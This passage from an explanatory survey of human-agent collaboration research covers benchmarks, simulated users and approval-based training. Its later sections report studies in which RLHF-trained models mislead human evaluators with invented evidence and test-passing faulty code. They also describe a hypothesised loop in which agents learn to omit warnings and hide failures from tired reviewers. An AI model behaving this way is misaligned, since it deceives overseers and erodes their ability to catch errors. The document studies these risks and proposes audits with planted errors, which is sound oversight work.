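In both of these methods, the simulated user mainly answers the model. Real colleagues also edit the same document, interrupt each other and send a second message before anyone has replied to the first. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment that allows all of this. A person and an agent can each change a shared workspace, such as a travel plan or a data notebook, and send messages at any time. The software notifies the agent of new messages and changes. Some parts of the environment can be private,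 such as the agent's search results.

The environment supports travel planning, data analysis and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The researchers measured whether the team delivered a result, how good the result was, how satisfied the person felt, and how evenly the person and the agent took the initiative. The initiative score is 1 when each sends half of the messages that direct the work, about 0.47 when one sends 90% of them, and 0 when one sends them all. A high score isn't necessarily good, since a person who keeps having to redirect the agent is also taking the initiative.

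With simulated users and a limit of 30 steps, teams often delivered fewer results than agents working alone, but those results tended to be better. For travel planning with GPT-4o, the agent alone delivered 87% of the plans, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. The best collaborative version delivered 74%, with an average quality of 0.67. If undelivered plans count as zero, the agent alone scores slightly higher, at 0.52 to the team's 0.49. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team scores higher by the same measure, at 0.64 to 0.57.

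Next, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, all of which produced a result. People preferred that result to the autonomous agent's in 86% of the travel-planning sessions, 74% of the data-analysis sessions and 66% of the writing sessions.

These preferences are good evidence that people could get closer to what they wanted by taking part. But the autonomous agent had only the initial request, and the judges had helped make the result they preferred. The comparison also doesn't account for the time they spent, or show how well they would have done without an agent.

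Satisfaction was highest for data analysis, at 4.1 out of 5, and lowest for writing, at 3.1. In data analysis, the agent wrote and ran most of the code while people asked new questions. In writing, people often knew the field and had firm views about how to organise the papers, so they had to guide the agent step by step. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, such as an agent not reporting that it had finished. In 40% of them, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the person had already answered.

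They also asked 20 professional travel planners and data analysts to compare this arrangement with one in which the person and the agent had to take turns. 70% of each group preferred to work without turns. One participant liked being able to "step in anytime to guide it".

### Varying how people take part

HAS-BENCH, the July 2026 benchmark by Wu, Huang and colleagues, separates human input into clarification, feedback and control. The invoice developer clarifies when she says which time zone to use, gives feedback when she criticises a draft, and exercises control when she allows or refuses a database command.

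The benchmark has 397 tasks. Across the five models tested, working as an equal partner with a simulated person raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over working alone. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing. On coding tasks, people took a larger share of the steps with Llama than with any other model (about 41%), but Llama's success rate stayed at 1.7%, which suggests it couldn't use the extra input.

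The benchmark's rescue rate is the share of an agent's failures that turn into successes when a person takes part, so it doesn't count tasks the agent solved alone but failed with a person. GPT-4.1 solved 5 of 31 airline tasks alone. With a simulated person, it solved 2 of the 26 it had failed, a rescue rate of 7.7%, but only 3 tasks in total. It must therefore have failed 4 of the 5 tasks it had solved alone.

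The researchers also allowed GPT-4.1 only one kind of input at a time. The first five rows of this table show how many tasks it now solved out of those it had failed alone. The last row shows how often it avoided taking a protected action without permission.

| What the task required | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding missing information | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
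| Meeting an unstated requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Reconciling several people's wishes | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Checking and improving a draft | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Adapting to a changed goal | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| Getting permission for protected actions | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Clarification helped most when the agent lacked information at the start, and feedback helped most when there was a draft to improve. Combining all three worked best only when the goal changed, and that result is based on at most 18 tasks. The other differences are often small, so they are more useful for deciding what kind of help to try than for ranking the kinds precisely.

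The 100% in the last row is limited evidence of safety because the measure counts a protected action as safe if someone approved it, whether or not approving it was wise. A developer who approved every command without reading it would also get a perfect score.

The timing of information also mattered. In coding and research, the researchers had the simulated person volunteer information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent. With this change, the agent and simulated person solved 27 tasks that the equal partnership had failed, but failed 13 that it had solved. The researchers attribute the losses to information that came too early or distracted the agent.

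### How simulated users differ from people

Training an agent with real people would require thousands of conversations, most of them with a bad early version of the agent. Simulated users make training on that scale practical, and they can reveal some real problems. When Shao and colleagues classified failures into 26 types, the types that were common with simulated users were mostly common with real users too (rank correlation 0.80). But agents overlooked the limits of their tools or surroundings in 28% of sessions with real users and only 13% of sessions with simulated ones.

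People also tried harder to finish. In Collaborative Gym, every team with a real person delivered a result, while the same agent with a simulated partner failed to deliver about a quarter of its travel plans. The simulated sessions had a 30-step limit and Collaborative Gym reports none for the real ones, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. Still, a person who wants a travel plan will work around an agent that ignores messages, which makes the agent look better and gives the person more work.

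Sun and colleagues' agent is an example of the opposite error. In simulation, it learned to ask almost no high-effort questions. But 33 people with programming experience who used it reported more high-effort questions, and more low-effort ones, than they did with the untrained model. The simulator labels a question low-effort if the full request contains the answer, but a person still has to find the answer, understand it and type it out.

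The participants rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. They said it asked the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, though some found its questions excessive or generic. It resolved 71% of the problems, hardly more than the untrained model's 70% and well below GPT-5's 85%. The training seems to have made the agent more pleasant to work with, but not much better at finishing the job. The participants could see the full problem description and a correct solution, so they could answer the agent's questions better than the invoice developer could.

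The choice of simulator also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five different models as the user, its interaction score ranged from 75 to 89, while its task score changed by less than four points. In HAS-BENCH, changing the simulated person's interaction style changed the coding success rate by up to 22 points and the bargaining success rate by up to 63. A single average can hide that an agent works well with patient users but badly with abrupt ones. GPT-4.1 also played the user and judged the results in that benchmark, and it was the agent as well in the tests of interaction style. It may handle messages written in its own style better than those from a hurried person.

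None of the rewards described here includes a penalty for time spent waiting for a reply. If the invoice agent asks a ten-word question at seven in the evening, CollabLLM's formula subtracts the same small amount whether the developer replies at once or the next morning. A simulator with a fixed goal also doesn't behave like someone who asks for Sydney dates on Monday, speaks to the accountants on Tuesday and then wants London dates. Agents trained with such simulators may need further training or testing with people who are busy, change their minds or give wrong answers.

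### Success, time and missed errors

With a perfect simulator, evaluators would still have to decide which results to report. Suppose a company gives each of two agents 100 bugs to fix and has the same developers review the changes. Agent A works alone until it finishes, while agent B asks questions and explains what it has changed.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the developers accepted | 90 | 85 |
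| Accepted changes with a serious error | 12 | 3 |
| Human time, including answers and review | 1,000 minutes | 1,500 minutes |

Agent A had more changes accepted and took less human time. But only 78 of its accepted changes were free of serious errors, compared with 82 of agent B's, and the developers missed nine more errors in agent A's work. If repairing a missed error takes more than about 56 minutes, agent B is worth the extra 500 minutes. The company needs all three figures to work this out.

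CollabLLM's study with real users recorded how long they spent, and HAS-BENCH counts human steps, each of which can take from a second to an hour. Neither reports how many errors people overlooked. Measuring this requires planting errors or checking the accepted work with a slower, independent review, which takes more effort than counting approvals.

### When approval is the reward

An error that a reviewer misses does further damage if developers use the reviewer's approval to train the next version of the agent. OpenAI trained CriticGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method in which a model learns to earn high scores from a second model that predicts people's ratings. If people sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is well written, the model can raise its score by improving its writing without becoming more accurate.

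In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run with their own tests.

After the agents were trained, people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also accepted more of the wrong outputs.

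| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read, yet often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to use them directly as the programming reward. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

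Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found major bugs in the code, including some that cut off part of the text. About 35% of the programming prompts were incomplete. When the relevant part of a passage is missing, a model can learn to sound persuasive but not to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the reading experiment that used general human preferences. With a newer model and a more realistic set-up, the misleading behaviour disappeared, but the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved the model's actual accuracy. They didn't re-run the other two experiments, and they don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

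The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong outputs from those models, but it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The bugs may also indicate that the risk is greatest when a model lacks information it needs. An invoice agent that doesn't know the tax rules and can't ask about them is like a model given half a passage. If it is rewarded for approval, it may only be able to improve its score by giving a confident explanation.

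### The proposed feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) worry that training agents on human approvals could weaken human review over time. A tired or inattentive person may approve an agent's work too quickly. If developers count that approval as a success and train on it, the agent may learn to write confident summaries, raise fewer doubts and present oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then examine its work less closely, making their approvals even less reliable for training.

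Suppose the invoice agent can warn the developer that payroll uses the same date function. At the end of a long day, she approves 95% of changes without a warning but only 70% of those with one, because she puts off the ones she would have to investigate. If approval earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the agent averages 0.95 without the warning and 0.70 with it. Training would favour omitting the warning, even though nobody meant to reward that and the warning was what she most needed to see.

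Separate evidence supports parts of this loop. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and approved more of them later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. Wen and colleagues' experiment would have supported the next step, in which flawed approval leads to more convincing errors, but that result is now in doubt.

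Mitchell and colleagues call the full loop "potential" and don't test it. They point out that companies evaluate agents partly by how users respond, but they don't show that any company trains an agent on users' hurried responses to permission requests, or that an agent has become harder to scrutinise as a result. They also suggest that an agent might learn where its overseer is unlikely to notice failures and hide problems there. Some agents have concealed failures in experiments, but that doesn't show that they learned to do so from approvals given by tired people.

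An experiment could test the central claim by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from the same people after hours of work. New reviewers, who didn't know which copy was which, would then check the work of both for errors the experimenters had already identified. If they missed more errors in the second copy's work, even though it made no more errors than the first, that would support the claim.

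Developers can check the approvals they train on without waiting for the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that preference training can support oversight only if someone audits approvals against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing. Planted errors could provide that measure. If a reviewer approved two planted errors in an afternoon, the developers could leave that afternoon's approvals out of the training data, or have someone else review the same work the next morning.
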